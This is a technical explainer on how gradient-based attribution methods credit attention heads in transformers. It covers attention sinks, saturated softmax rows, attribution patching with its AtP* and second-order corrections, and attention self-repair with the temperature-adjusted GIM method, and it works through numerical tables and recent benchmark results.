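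*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the same effect as a gate. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is the weighted average of the other value vectors multiplied by a gate, $1 - A_{\text{sink}}$. In the example, the gate is 0.2 and the other token's value is 5. As the sink's score rises, the gate decreases at the rate $A_{\text{sink}}(1 - A_{\text{sink}}) = 0.16$, which multiplied by 5 gives the 0.8 in the table.

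So the score gradient of a sink fades for the same reason as that of any other saturated token. If the rest of the head would supply 5, different sink weights give the following results:

| Sink weight | Head's contribution | Attention times gradient of the sink | Score gradient of the sink | Drop after knockout of the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.25 | −2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.80 | −4.0 |
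| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −4.95 |

In the last row both attributions are close to zero, although removing the sink's score would raise the target by almost 5. Such rows occur when the task requires a head to stay inactive. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained a one-layer, one-head model on a task in which the head must act only at a trigger token. At non-trigger tokens, the model put nearly all its attention weight on the first position, averaged over 1,000 test examples. A version with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, did about as well without a sink.

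Whether near-zero credit for such a head is a mistake depends on whether the credit is meant to measure what the head contributes now or what it could contribute if its attention changed. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed single heads from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a head with a high average weight on the first token hardly changed accuracy in any of the models. This result agrees with weight-level credit, as did the BERT pruning described earlier. It shows that these heads contribute little at present, but not what they would contribute if they stopped attending to the sink.

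Small effects also add up when many heads are removed at once. Sok and colleagues removed the heads with the highest sink weights and measured average accuracy over eight tests. At a 12.5% pruning ratio, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

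### Real sinks are not exactly empty

The assumption of a zero value vector is only roughly true. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of the other tokens, which have a similarity of about +0.2 with one another. When they shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also finds that small sink values aren't redundant and describes them as a shared bias that the head adds to the output at every token.

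Weight-level credit can reflect this direct contribution. If the sink in the example had a weight gradient of −0.5 instead of 0, its attention times gradient would be −0.4 and its score gradient −0.88. Both values include the effect of the sink's content, which opposes the target, but the score gradient also includes the effect of the sink reducing the weight on the other token.

Some indirect evidence suggests that score gradients at real sinks are far from negligible. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) measured the size of the training loss's gradient with respect to each token's vector at the input to an attention layer. In models including Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. In a one-billion-parameter model they trained, the excess came through the keys and even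 more through the values.

The gradient that comes through the values is the sum of $A_j u$ over all the queries that attend to the token, so any token with a lot of attention gets a large one, whether or not it is important. Attention times gradient then multiplies this sum by the sink's very short value vector. The key gradients are more informative because a gradient can reach a key only through the score gradients. A spike in the key gradients means that the score gradients at the sink have a substantial sum over the whole text, but we can't infer from it how large they are in a single row. The target was also the training loss rather than a logit.

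### How concentrated is attention in current models?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token receives an average of 71% of the attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 63% in the one-billion-parameter LLaMA. By their measure, which accounts for the direction of the value vectors, it supplies only 14% and 24% of the output. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that 60% of all heads in Qwen3-4B give the first token an average weight above 0.4, as do 75% of heads from layer 16 onwards.

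The rest of the row is fairly diffuse. The average entropy in LLaMA-3.1-8B is 1.21 (using natural logarithms), equivalent to an even split over about three tokens. Leaving out the first token raises it to 2.61, equivalent to an even split over about 14. Measuring concentration on complete rows would therefore make the model's attention look very selective, even though most of the concentration comes from the sink.

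Saturation on a content token seems to be rarer. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored the heads of two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models by how well they retrieve distant tokens. Only a small minority scored high, mostly in later layers, and the majority relied on nearby text or on sinks. Retrieval heads are the most likely to saturate on a content token because they copy from one place. If they do, a sum of score gradients would hide some of the heads that matter most for questions about a long document.

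No single case describes a whole model. On texts of 8,000 tokens, *ProxyAttn* (2025) found that the heads of a Llama model differ mainly in how widely they spread their attention, and much less in which tokens they favour. The same head can also change from one row to the next. Besides the rigid heads mentioned above, *From Rigid to Dynamic* describes heads whose entropy varies with the query.

Training appears to make attention rows more concentrated. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that the softmax itself causes this during optimisation and that attention sinks can result. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences have lower attention entropy at every text length it tested.

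Some newer models use *gated attention*, which multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 computed from the input, so the head can stay inactive without a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites measurements on a 15-billion-parameter model in which gating cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate suppresses the head's output after the weighted sum, so measuring its effect requires a gradient at the gate. Kimi K3 uses linear attention, which has no softmax, in 69 of its 93 layers, so the formulas above apply only to the other 24.

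The prompt also matters, because a model trained with a special start token always in first place loses its sink if that token is left out, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). An attribution computed on a prompt without that token describes heads in a state that is rare in normal use. Excluding the first token from the analysis doesn't remove every sink, since *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found others later in the text in six of 11 model families.

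### Which disagreement should be common?

In models with ordinary softmax attention, the most common disagreement should be about the sink, which gets little or no credit at the weights and negative credit at the scores. Sinks should also make disagreements about other tokens less common because, as shown earlier, a sink can turn a token's negative score gradient positive. For example, if the diffuse row gains a sink with 70% of the weight and a weight gradient of 0, the four original tokens have a weight of 0.075 each, and the mean gradient falls from 2.5 to 0.75.

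| Token | Attention times gradient | Score gradient | Score gradient without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0 | −0.525 | |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.244 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.169 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.094 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.019 | −0.375 |

All four ordinary tokens now have positive credit at both levels. The negative credit that tokens 3 and 4 had before has moved to the sink, which many heat maps leave out.

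If the sink's weight gradient is zero and the other tokens support the target on average, an ordinary token gets a negative score gradient only when its weight gradient is below $1 - A_{\text{sink}}$ times the average for ordinary tokens. At LLaMA-3.1-8B's average sink weight, this threshold is 29% of the ordinary-token average. In the gated model, where the sink weight is 4.8%, the threshold is 95%. Sign disagreements about ordinary tokens should therefore be much more common in models with gated attention. This prediction is based only on attention weights. Testing it would require computing both kinds of credit on the same rows, in one model with gates and one without.

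## How can credit reach the queries and keys of a saturated head?

Unlike values, queries and keys affect a head's output only through the attention scores. In a saturated head, small changes in the scores barely change the weights, so the gradient gives almost no credit to the query and key that made the head attend where it does. One way to recover that credit is to compute the weights that a different query or key would have produced, then multiply the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. This method computes the softmax exactly and approximates only the rest of the network.

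### Attribution patching and its false negatives

Researchers often test whether a component matters by *activation patching*. They run the model on a clean prompt and a reference prompt, then rerun the clean prompt with one component's activation replaced by the one from the reference prompt, and measure how much the target changes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of prompts that ask for the country of Barcelona and the country of Beijing. Replacing a key in the Barcelona prompt with the corresponding key from the Beijing prompt tests whether the original key helps the model answer "Spain".

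Every replacement needs its own run, and on a prompt of 1,024 tokens a model like Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together. For an activation $n$, the estimate is

$$(n_{\text{reference}} - n_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n},$$

which takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts.

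Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank the components, then check the top ones by actually patching them. False negatives are the more serious error, because a component that ranks too low is never checked, while one that ranks too high only wastes a run.

They found two causes of false negatives. One is cancellation, where a component's effects along different paths through the later layers nearly cancel, so a small error in one of them can reduce the estimate to near zero. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient at a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. The other cause is saturation, which affects queries and keys.

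With the query fixed, a score is a linear function of the key. For a key at token $j$, attribution patching therefore amounts to multiplying each score gradient by the change in that score and adding up over the queries that can attend to the token:

$$\sum_{\text{queries}} A_j (g_j - \bar g)(s'_j - s_j)$$

Here $s'_j$ is the score with the patched key. Within the head, the only approximation is in the softmax.

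### Recomputing the softmax

The improved method, AtP\*, combines GradDrop with a correction for queries and keys. To correct a query, Kramár and colleagues combine the patched query with the clean keys, apply the softmax to get a new row of weights $A'_k$, and estimate the effect as

$$\sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\, g_k.$$

For a key, they compute the same sum for every query that can attend to it and add up the results. The weight gradients come from the clean run, so the estimate is still linear from the weights onwards.

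Computing a separate row for every combination of key and query would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But patching one key changes only one score in each row, which leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to one another. It is enough to find the patched token's new weight, whose log-odds shift by exactly the change in the score:

$$\log\frac{A'_j}{1-A'_j} = \log\frac{A_j}{1-A_j} + (s'_j - s_j)$$

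The row then contributes

$$\frac{(A'_j - A_j)(g_j - \bar g)}{1 - A_j}$$

to the estimate. With this shortcut, correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

Both earlier formulas are special cases of this one. If the score changes very little, $A'_j - A_j$ is approximately $A_j(1-A_j)$ times the change in score, so the result is approximately the score gradient times that change. If the score falls to minus infinity, $A'_j$ is zero and the result is the negative of the knockout effect, which measures a drop rather than a change.

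The correction uses weight gradients, but it avoids the problem of their arbitrary zero point. The old and new weights both sum to one, so the changes sum to zero, and for any constant $c$

$$\sum_k (A'_k - A_k)(g_k - c) = \sum_k (A'_k - A_k)\, g_k.$$

Moving a value bias out of the head therefore leaves this estimate unchanged.

### A saturated row, patched

Take the saturated row of the previous section, with weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and weight gradients 4, 3 and 1, and suppose a patched key lowers the first score by 6. The score gradient is 0.039, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.24. The new weights are actually 0.108, 0.446 and 0.446, and the corrected estimate is

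$$-0.872 \times 4 + 0.436 \times 3 + 0.436 \times 1 \approx -1.74.$$

Subtracting 4 from all three gradients gives 0 − 0.436 − 1.308, which is again −1.74.

| Change in token 1's score | Its new weight | Predicted from the score gradient | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0.99995 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| −1 | 0.947 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| −2 | 0.869 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| −4 | 0.473 | −0.16 | −1.01 |
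| −6 | 0.108 | −0.24 | −1.74 |
| −10 | 0.002 | −0.39 | −1.96 |

The first row of the table shows that the score gradient can also overestimate. Token 1 has only 2% of the weight left to gain, so raising its score further has very little effect.

For one key in one row, the two estimates always have the same sign. Patching a query can change all the scores in the row at once, and then an estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a new query doesn't change the first score, raises the second by 5 and lowers the third by 5. The score gradients predict that the target will rise by 0.10, mostly because the third token, which has the lowest gradient, loses weight. But that token started with only 1% of the weight, so it can't lose much. The second token's weight rises from 1% to 60%, nearly all of it taken from the first token, and the target falls by 0.56.

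### What the correction achieved in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-12B, on the Barcelona prompts, they compared the true and estimated ranks of every query, key, value and head output at every token. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys much too low. In many of these cases, the patch changed an attention weight substantially, as expected if the head was saturated. Both parts of AtP\* reduced the number of false negatives, and most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

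They report this result as a plot of ranks for one pair of prompts. When averaging over many prompts, they recommend the softmax correction without GradDrop for attention components, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts and GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer. They evaluated only how well the method ranks components, so their results don't show whether the estimated effects are the right size.

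### Errors after the head

The corrected estimate still assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), that assumption is the main source of error in attribution patching, and nonlinearity at the patched component contributes much less. If that holds for queries and keys, recomputing the softmax corrects the smaller source of error.

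Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion,

$$\tfrac12\, \delta^\top H\, \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the target. The full matrix would be far too large to compute, but only its product with $\delta$ is needed, and a second backward pass provides that. The whole correction costs about three times as much as a single backward pass. For large changes, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one.

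They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. In the names task, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the facts task, it completes a factual statement.

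| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works very well on the names task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single second-order step makes the estimates worse. On the facts task, the correction helps only a little. Integrated gradients would recover each head's exact effect given enough steps, but with ten steps it also leaves an error of 40.6% on the Gemma facts task. Something other than curvature may therefore account for much of the remaining error there.

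Over all heads, not just the five most important, the errors are much smaller. The median falls from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of heads, so their results don't cover queries and keys. A head's output comes after its softmax, so saturation of the softmax can't cause an error there.

Their evidence against local nonlinearity comes from neurons in the MLP layers, which alternate with the attention layers. Each neuron applies an activation function $f$ to its input $z$ and outputs $a = f(z)$. They found that the target's second derivative with respect to $z$ was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. But the chain rule gives

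$$\frac{d^2L}{dz^2} = \frac{dL}{da} f''(z) + \frac{d^2L}{da^2} f'(z)^2,$$

and the local nonlinearity contributes the whole first term, including the factor $dL/da$. Their comparison leaves this factor out. It varies from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be low even if the first term caused most of the error.

Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function is the same intervention, but attribution patching has to approximate the function by a straight line only in the first case. They also compared the two in Pythia-2.8B, where the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it. Most of the error before the function therefore seems to be local. Queries and keys are in a similar position, since they feed into a nonlinearity that can be flat.

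Zhang and Wang also compared their second-order correction with their own implementation of AtP\* on heads in Pythia-410M. Plain attribution patching had an error of 4.4%, AtP\* 2.9% and the second-order correction 1.0%. These results provide little evidence about AtP\*'s query and key correction, because the comparison again covers head outputs and because Zhang and Wang describe AtP\*'s softmax step as linearising the backward pass, whereas the original method recomputes the softmax exactly.

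Using a gradient for the layers after the head can still cause large errors when someone edits keys. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, measured these errors by computing the head's response exactly and then applying the gradient from the unedited run, as AtP\* does. They changed keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as if tokens had moved by 16 or 128 positions, and compared the predictions with the effects of 92,160 real edits. The predictions had the right sign at least 95% of the time. Their average error was 36% to 51% smaller than the error from predicting no change, which is still about half to two thirds of the size of the average effect. Since the head's response was exact, this error came from the later layers.

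Linearising the head as well made the predictions worse than predicting no change. Part of that failure comes from the position encoding rather than the softmax. The model encodes position by rotating keys, and a straight line approximates a large rotation poorly. Swapping in another key, as attribution patching does, avoids this error because the score is linear in the key.

### Can a second-order term replace the exact softmax?

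In the example, the second derivative of the target with respect to the first score is −0.038. When that score falls by 6, the second-order term is −0.68 and the total predicted change is −0.91, about half the true change of −1.74. When it falls by 10, the prediction is −2.27, which overshoots the true change of −1.96. Splitting the fall of 6 into five steps gives −1.79, close to the true −1.74.

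The single-step version fails completely when the head is more saturated. If one token has a weight of 0.999999, lowering its score by 20 moves nearly all the weight to other tokens, but the first- and second-order terms together predict only about 0.02% of the effect because both contain the factor $1 - A_j$. Recomputing the softmax takes less compute than a second-order correction and works however saturated the head is.

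The two corrections can be combined. The exact change in the weights gives the exact change in the head's output, $\Delta o = \sum_k (A'_k - A_k) v_k$. Using $\Delta o$ as the change $\delta$ in the second-order formula would correct part of the error that arises after the head. Neither paper tests this combination.

Another approach is to measure some of attribution patching's errors directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that these errors concentrate in a few components and recur across prompts. On factual completion, learning each head's typical error from a few prompts reduced the error in its estimated average effect by 75% to 79%. They tested heads and MLP neurons. Errors for queries and keys may recur less reliably, because saturation depends on the attention row.

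### Patching a key and a value together

Replacing everything a token supplies to a head changes both its key and its value, and the two effects don't add up. If each value vector changes by $\varepsilon_j$, the sum of the separate effects leaves out

$$\sum_j (A'_j - A_j)\, u \cdot \varepsilon_j,$$

where $u$ is again the gradient at the head's output. Suppose that in the example the patch also lowers token 1's weight gradient from 4 to 1. The value change alone would lower the target by 0.98 × 3 = 2.94, and the key change alone by 1.74. Adding them predicts a fall of 4.68, more than the 3.96 that the head contributes in total. The real fall is 2.07, because after the key changes, the head hardly reads the new value.

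Huang and colleagues replaced keys and values together in two small Qwen models. Including this term cut the error in the predicted effect on the answer by 89% to 99.6%, compared with adding the separate effects of replacing the keys and replacing the values.

### How far must a score rise?

Saturation also makes the score gradient understate the effect of the keys of tokens that receive little attention. If a patch raises the second score in the example by 6, that token's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.80 and the target falls by 0.77, but the score gradient predicts a fall of only 0.06.

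Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a simple threshold for such jumps. To make a small weight $A_j$ large, its score has to rise by about

$$\log \frac{1}{A_j}.$$

This follows from the log-odds formula above. A small weight has log-odds of approximately $-\log(1/A_j)$ and a weight of one half has log-odds of zero, so the score must rise by about $\log(1/A_j)$ for the weight to reach one half. This threshold is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 and 13.8 for a weight of one in a million. The weight changes fairly sharply around the threshold. A weight of 0.01 reaches only 0.12 when the score rises by 2.6, but 0.88 when it rises by 6.6. For the same reason, token 1's score has to fall by about 3.9, which is $\log(1/0.02)$, before it loses half its weight.

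Tanyel and Ayvaz use the threshold to explain how an intervention can create attention that the original inputs would not produce. Researchers sometimes copy only the part of a token's internal vector along one learned direction from another input. Let $a$ be the gradient of the score with respect to that vector, and $\Delta$ the difference between the vector's values on the two inputs. To first order, copying the whole vector changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, while copying only the part along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If $a = (0, 5)$ and $\Delta = (4, 0)$, copying the whole vector leaves the score unchanged, but copying only the part along $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ raises it by 10, which takes a weight of 0.01 to more than 0.99.

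In six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, this first-order description matched the changes in attention well in the first layer that read the patched vector. But comparing the largest possible score change with the threshold did no better than the best of three simpler predictors at predicting where a learned direction would act through attention. Those predictors included the size of $\Delta$ and the attention weight.

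## Do score gradients overlook tokens that carry the same information?

They can when a head attends to two tokens that support the target equally. Lowering one token's score moves weight to the other, so the output hardly changes. Both tokens then get score gradients near zero, even if removing both would ruin the model's prediction. Edin and colleagues, who first posted their paper in May 2025, call this *attention self-repair*. In a saturated head, the gradient is a poor estimate of the effect of a large change in one score. Here the estimate is about right, because changing either score alone has little effect.

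### Two tokens with the same content

Their example is a row with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whose values are the single numbers 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. Removing either of the first two scores gives all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both sends the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0. (The third weight has to be a rounded zero, because knocking out a whole row is undefined.)

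We can compare the credits by giving the third token a little weight. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and weight gradients of 1, 1 and 0, the weighted mean gradient is 0.98.

| Token | Weight | Weight gradient | Attention times gradient | Score gradient | Drop after knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

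Knocking out tokens 1 and 2 together lowers the target by 0.98, about 25 times the sum of the two separate drops. If we knock them out one after the other, the first knockout lowers the target by 0.02 and the second by a further 0.96. Averaging over the two orders gives each token 0.49, which is its *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide a joint effect fairly.

Attention times gradient gives exactly this answer, but only because the third token's weight gradient is zero. A value bias that raised all three gradients by 1 would double the two credits without changing the joint drop.

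### Why the score gradients cancel

Edin and colleagues state the result as a proposition. Let $I_\epsilon$ be the set of tokens whose weight is above a small threshold $\epsilon$. They assume that all these tokens contribute about equally per unit of weight:

$$g_j \approx g_k \approx c \quad \text{for all } j, k \in I_\epsilon.$$

Then the score gradient of every token in the set is close to zero. To prove it, take the pairwise form of the score gradient and split the sum:

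$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = A_j \Big[ \sum_{k \in I_\epsilon} A_k (g_j - g_k) + \sum_{k \notin I_\epsilon} A_k (g_j - g_k) \Big]$$

The first sum is close to zero because the gradients in the set are nearly equal, and the second is small because the tokens outside the set have little weight.

That last step needs the outside tokens to have little weight *in total*. In a long row, 900 tokens with a weight of 0.001 each hold 90% of the attention, although every one of them is below a threshold of 0.01. A bound makes the condition explicit. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between gradients inside the set, $r$ the total weight outside it and $D$ the largest difference between any two gradients in the row. Then

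$$\Big| \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} \Big| \le A_j (\delta + rD).$$

In the example, $\delta = 0$, $r = 0.02$ and $D = 1$, so the bound is 0.49 × 0.02 ≈ 0.01, which is the actual score gradient.

A near-zero score gradient can also mean that attention doesn't matter at all, as when all the value vectors in an attention row are identical. The example differs from this case only because a token with 2% of the weight has different content.

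Attention sinks should make self-repair weaker. Suppose the two matching tokens have weights of 0.15 each, and the other 0.7 goes to a sink whose weight gradient is zero. Removing one matching token moves most of its weight to the sink. Each matching token's score gradient is 0.105, compared with an attention times gradient of 0.15. The drops from knocking out each token separately add up to 0.25, compared with 0.30 for knocking out both together. A correction therefore has much less to restore in rows with a heavy sink.

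### A softer softmax for the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' remedy, the *temperature-adjusted softmax gradient*, changes only the backward pass, so the model's prediction stays the same. When backpropagation reaches a softmax, the method divides the scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the weights and uses these flatter weights to calculate the score gradients. Tokens that had little weight then have more influence on the comparison, so the gradients are less likely to cancel.

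Dividing scores by 2 replaces each weight by its square root, rescaled so that the row sums to one. In the example, the square roots are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.141, which become 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. The mean gradient falls to 0.908, and the first token's credit becomes

$$0.454 \times (1 - 0.908) \approx 0.042.$$

That is four times the original score gradient, but the two tokens together still get only 0.083 of the 0.98 that the head would lose without them. (Exact differentiation of the softened softmax would include another factor of one half.)

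How much credit the method restores depends on the rest of the row. Suppose 98 tokens, rather than one, share the remaining 2% of the weight. Their softened weights then add up to 0.5, the matching tokens get 0.25 each, and each matching token's credit is 0.125. The pair gets three times as much credit as before, although its joint effect is the same.

The softened weights still sum to one, so the credits in a row still sum to zero and don't depend on the value bias. But the method also changes the credits in rows without redundant tokens. In the row with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and weight gradients 4, 3 and 1, token 2's credit changes from −0.03 to +0.04. In the saturated row with weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the same gradients, token 1's credit rises from 0.04 to 0.28. So if the method improves an attribution, correcting for redundant tokens may not be the reason. Edin and colleagues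 acknowledge that they can't establish a causal link between correcting self-repair and the better results.

### How common is attention self-repair?

To look for it in real models, Edin and colleagues applied three filters to the attention rows for each input:

- The row had to contain at least one weight whose attention times gradient was in the top 1% for the whole model.
- At least two tokens in the row had to have a weight above 0.01.
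- The weight gradients of those tokens had to be similar, with a standard deviation of less than 0.1 times their mean.

They found between 65 and 1,200 such rows per input, a small share of all rows. A model with 512 heads computes about 172,000 rows on a text of 336 tokens, the average length in FEVER, one of their datasets. But the first filter had already limited the search to rows that seemed to matter for the prediction.

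The third filter depends on the arbitrary zero point of the weight gradients. For gradients of 4, 3 and 1, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.47, so the row fails. A value bias that added 20 to each gradient would reduce the ratio to 0.055, and the row would pass, even though the effect of every knockout in it would be unchanged. The filters also don't check how much weight lies outside the set. The counts are therefore a rough guide to how often the cancellation happens.

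For the selected rows, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest scores, both separately and together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They measured each effect as the change in $\sum_k A_k g_k$, with the weight gradients held fixed, so that later components couldn't compensate for the removal.

Part of this result follows from how the rows were selected. When the heavily weighted tokens have equal gradients and the remaining tokens have lower ones on average, the group knockout formula guarantees that the joint drop exceeds the sum. The experiment is useful mainly for showing that such rows exist among the important ones and that the gap can be large.

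The temperature-adjusted gradient assigned more credit than the ordinary gradient to the scores that interacted most strongly. When Edin and colleagues repeated the test with three scores, the adjusted gradient was also closer to the joint effect than either the ordinary gradient or the sum of the effects of removing each score separately. Changing the similarity threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 didn't alter the findings, though the looser threshold included rows with less self-repair.

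### Results for the full method

The temperature adjustment is one of three parts of *gradient interaction modifications* (GIM). The other two are rules for normalisation layers and for products, both taken from relevance propagation.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where a method must find the *circuit*, the part of the model that performs a given task. The tasks include choosing the right name in a sentence, simple arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. GIM ranks the connections between components by *edge attribution patching*, a version of attribution patching that takes the gradient at the input of the receiving component. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, from 0.1% to 100% of them, and replaces the values of the rest with values from a different prompt. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the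 correct answer remains and averages this over circuit sizes.

| Method | Average circuit score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain edge attribution patching | 0.93 |
| Best integrated-gradients variant | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

A score can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components working against the answer can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does. GIM also needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs several.

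The size of the lead depends on the metric. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, point out that very high values on the first metric at some circuit sizes can hide poor results at others, and that large circuits dominate the average. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. The benchmark's second metric measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's in either direction, so lower is better. GIM and the best integrated-gradients variant both average 0.07 on it, and plain edge attribution patching averages 0.08. Edin and colleagues consider this metric flawed because it penalises a method for correctly finding components that oppose the answer.

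GIM is also no longer the strongest method on the benchmark. Matryoshka attribution learns to rank components by training a mask over them for all circuit sizes at once. It significantly outperformed every baseline its developers ran, including GIM. On the official leaderboard it scores 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These scores aren't directly comparable with GIM's 2.13 because the leaderboard uses a secret test set.

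Edin and colleagues also ran deletion tests on input tokens, using seven models and six datasets. GIM had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency for most combinations of model and dataset. AttnLRP, an earlier set of backward rules, came closest to GIM and scored best on several combinations. In single-layer tests, GIM was clearly better than the other methods in early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly better in middle and late layers.

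### The temperature step adds little

Edin and colleagues test each part of GIM by removing it from the full method and by adding it alone to the plain gradient method. Removing the temperature step often changes the results little and sometimes improves them. The averages below, calculated from their published results, cover five models and four of the datasets, two for fact-checking and two for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and tweets.

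| Changes to the backward pass | Comprehensiveness ↑ | Sufficiency ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Temperature only | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Product rule only | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Normalisation and product rules | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| All three (GIM) | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The normalisation and product rules together provide about 97% of the improvement on both measures, much more than either does alone. Their joint result comes from running GIM at a temperature of 1, which leaves the softmax unchanged. The temperature step has no such effect when added alone, and adding it to the other two changes each average by only 0.01, while standard deviations in these experiments are often around 0.1.

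Its effect also varies between models. Removing it from GIM lowers average comprehensiveness from 0.67 to 0.64 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.73 to 0.69 in Qwen2.5-3B, but makes no difference in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing it improves both measures, raising comprehensiveness from 0.68 to 0.72 and lowering sufficiency from 0.32 to 0.26. Edin and colleagues noticed that this model's gradients were about a hundred times as large as the others' but couldn't show that this caused the improvement. Size alone can't explain it, because multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies every credit by 100 at any temperature, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

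The choice of temperature matters surprisingly little. Edin and colleagues chose 2 using two datasets with Gemma-2-2B, and they report that very high temperatures make the results worse. But the damage is modest even at a temperature of 100, where the backward pass weights all tokens almost equally. On the two fact-checking datasets and the film reviews, raising the temperature from 2 to 100 lowers comprehensiveness from 0.67 to 0.65 and worsens sufficiency from 0.24 to 0.30. If the exact treatment of the softmax were responsible for most of GIM's success, discarding nearly all the information about where the heads attended should have done more harm.

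These ablations concern input tokens, and the temperature step may contribute more to the circuit score of 2.13, though some evidence from circuits suggests otherwise. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested RelP, which has similar rules for normalisation and products but holds the attention weights constant, so no credit passes through the softmax. On the benchmark's second metric, RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. GIM's results on the same tasks average 0.11, so passing credit back to the scores brought no visible benefit there. However, plain edge attribution patching also averaged 0.08, so this metric hardly separates the methods.

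### When should redundant tokens get joint credit?

Edin and colleagues defend giving credit to both tokens with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Both soldiers are responsible, even though the prisoner would still have died if one of them had not fired.

They also caution that joint credit is right only if the change of interest would move several scores together. In the example row, for instance, a patch could lower only token 1's score by 6, or lower the scores of tokens 1 and 2 by 6 each. If the target is linear in the head's output, recomputing the softmax gives the true drop in the target for each patch.

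| Predicted drop in the target | Only token 1's score falls | Both scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score gradient | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Temperature-adjusted gradient | 0.25 | 0.50 |
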